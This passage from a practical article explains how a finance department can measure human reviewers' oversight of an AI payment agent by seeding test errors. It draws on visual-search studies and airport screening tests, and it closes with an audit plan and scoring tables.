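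Seeded errors make mistakes less rare, so they may improve the review they are meant to measure. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the real searches contained one. Half of the students also got 50 extra searches spread through the session, all with a T and with feedback afterwards. They found more of the targets in the real searches. An equally large group that got the extra searches in one block improved by a similar amount.

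But in a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the extra searches. There was little sign of benefit for a target that had never appeared in them. If all of a company's seeded errors are missing discounts, its reviewers may get better at spotting those and remain just as likely to miss a changed bank account. Its catch rate would then rise much faster than its losses fell.

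Other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slowing people's responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A company should therefore use seeded errors mainly to measure its review, and not rely on them to improve it.

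### Keep the test realistic

Airports have long used seeded errors. Their X-ray machines can project a fictional gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag, then display a message that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

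Screeners at that airport detected an average of 88% of the projected threats. They may have caught some by recognising the tests, and the researchers warn that screeners could start looking for flaws in the image instead of weapons. Payment reviewers could likewise notice that test invoices always arrive on a Monday, or that the supplier has no payment history. A team can check for this by asking a few employees to sort test payments from real ones. If they do better than chance without looking for errors, the test payments need to be more realistic.

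People also tell each other about tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items through airport checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A finance department should have someone outside the team prepare its seeded errors, and should replace those errors regularly.

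The GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from projected images in 2013. Some machines had image projection turned off because of software problems. By late 2016, the agency in charge had issued new procedures for collecting the data. A company should likewise confirm each month that the test payments reached the reviewers and that the log recorded their decisions.

Reviewers should know that the company runs tests, but not which payments are tests. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell their students in advance, but an ethics board had approved the deception. At work, secret tests could damage trust and may break employment rules. Knowing about the tests will probably make reviewers somewhat more careful, which is acceptable if the company keeps running them.

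### Never let a seeded payment go out

A seeded payment that reaches the bank loses real money, so stopping it can't depend on the reviewer catching it. The payment system should keep a list of seeded payments that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see or change, and should refuse to send any payment on it. It should block them only after the reviewer decides, because a visible block would reveal the test. Before the first test, the team should approve a few seeded payments itself and confirm that no money is sent.

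Even if no money is sent, a reviewer who spots the error in a test payment may email the supplier or procurement. The system should therefore intercept messages about test payments or tell the reviewer it's a test as soon as they start writing one. The team also has to keep test payments out of the accounts and reviewers' corrections to them out of anything the agent learns from.

### Don't turn clicks or minutes into targets

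Once reviewers know that managers count opened contracts, they can open every contract without reading any. If managers require five minutes per payment, a reviewer can leave the page open while answering email. Both measures would improve while the catch rate stayed the same. The team should use these measures to explain misses, not to reward people.

Reviewers can also inflate catch rates by rejecting more of everything or warning each other about test payments. They have less reason to do either if managers use the results to fix the prompt and the workload before judging anyone's performance.

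### An audit plan for the payment agent

This plan is for the department in the earlier examples, where ten reviewers handle 1,000 payments a month. Of those payments, 100 are high-risk and about 20 are wrong.

| Step | What to do |
|---|---|
| Choose the errors | Missing discount, changed bank account, duplicate invoice, misread total |
| Prepare the tests | Have someone outside the team write 96 seeded errors, 24 of each kind, and a similar correct payment for each |
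| Make them safe | Block all 192 test payments in the payment system, and try out the block first |
| Spread them out | Seed 16 errors a month for six months at random times, half among high-risk payments and half among routine ones |
| Log | Record which documents were on screen before the decision, the decision, the reason, the time taken and the payments since the last known mistake |
| Score | Calculate the catch rate for each kind of error, the share of correct payments rejected, and d′ |
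| Give feedback | Show reviewers the errors they missed after a random delay |
| Repeat | Change one thing, write new errors and run the test again |

The seeded errors raise the error rate from 2% to about 3.5%, or slightly less once the correct test payments are included. The increase is larger among high-risk payments. The department may therefore perform slightly better in the test than it normally does. With 24 errors of each kind, the margin of error for a single kind is about 20 percentage points, so only large differences between kinds are meaningful.

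Suppose reviewers catch 58 of the 96 errors (60%) and reject 5% of correct payments. Their d′ is about 1.9, and the true catch rate is probably between 51% and 70%. If the seeded errors resemble the real ones, between six and ten wrong payments go out each month. The log can then show what to change:

| What happened in most of the misses | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers opened nothing | Give them more time, or fewer payments to review |
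| They opened only the invoice | Put the relevant contract clause in the prompt |
| They saw the clause and approved anyway | Show the clause beside the invoice total, and state the effect of paying |
| They noticed the problem but paid | Make returning a payment as easy as approving it |

A second round of 96 errors would probably detect an improvement from 60% to 80%, but could easily miss one from 60% to 70%. The department should decide before the first round what result would be too low. For example, if reviewers still miss most changed bank accounts with an improved prompt, the agent should no longer be able to propose payments to new accounts until software can compare them with the details on file.
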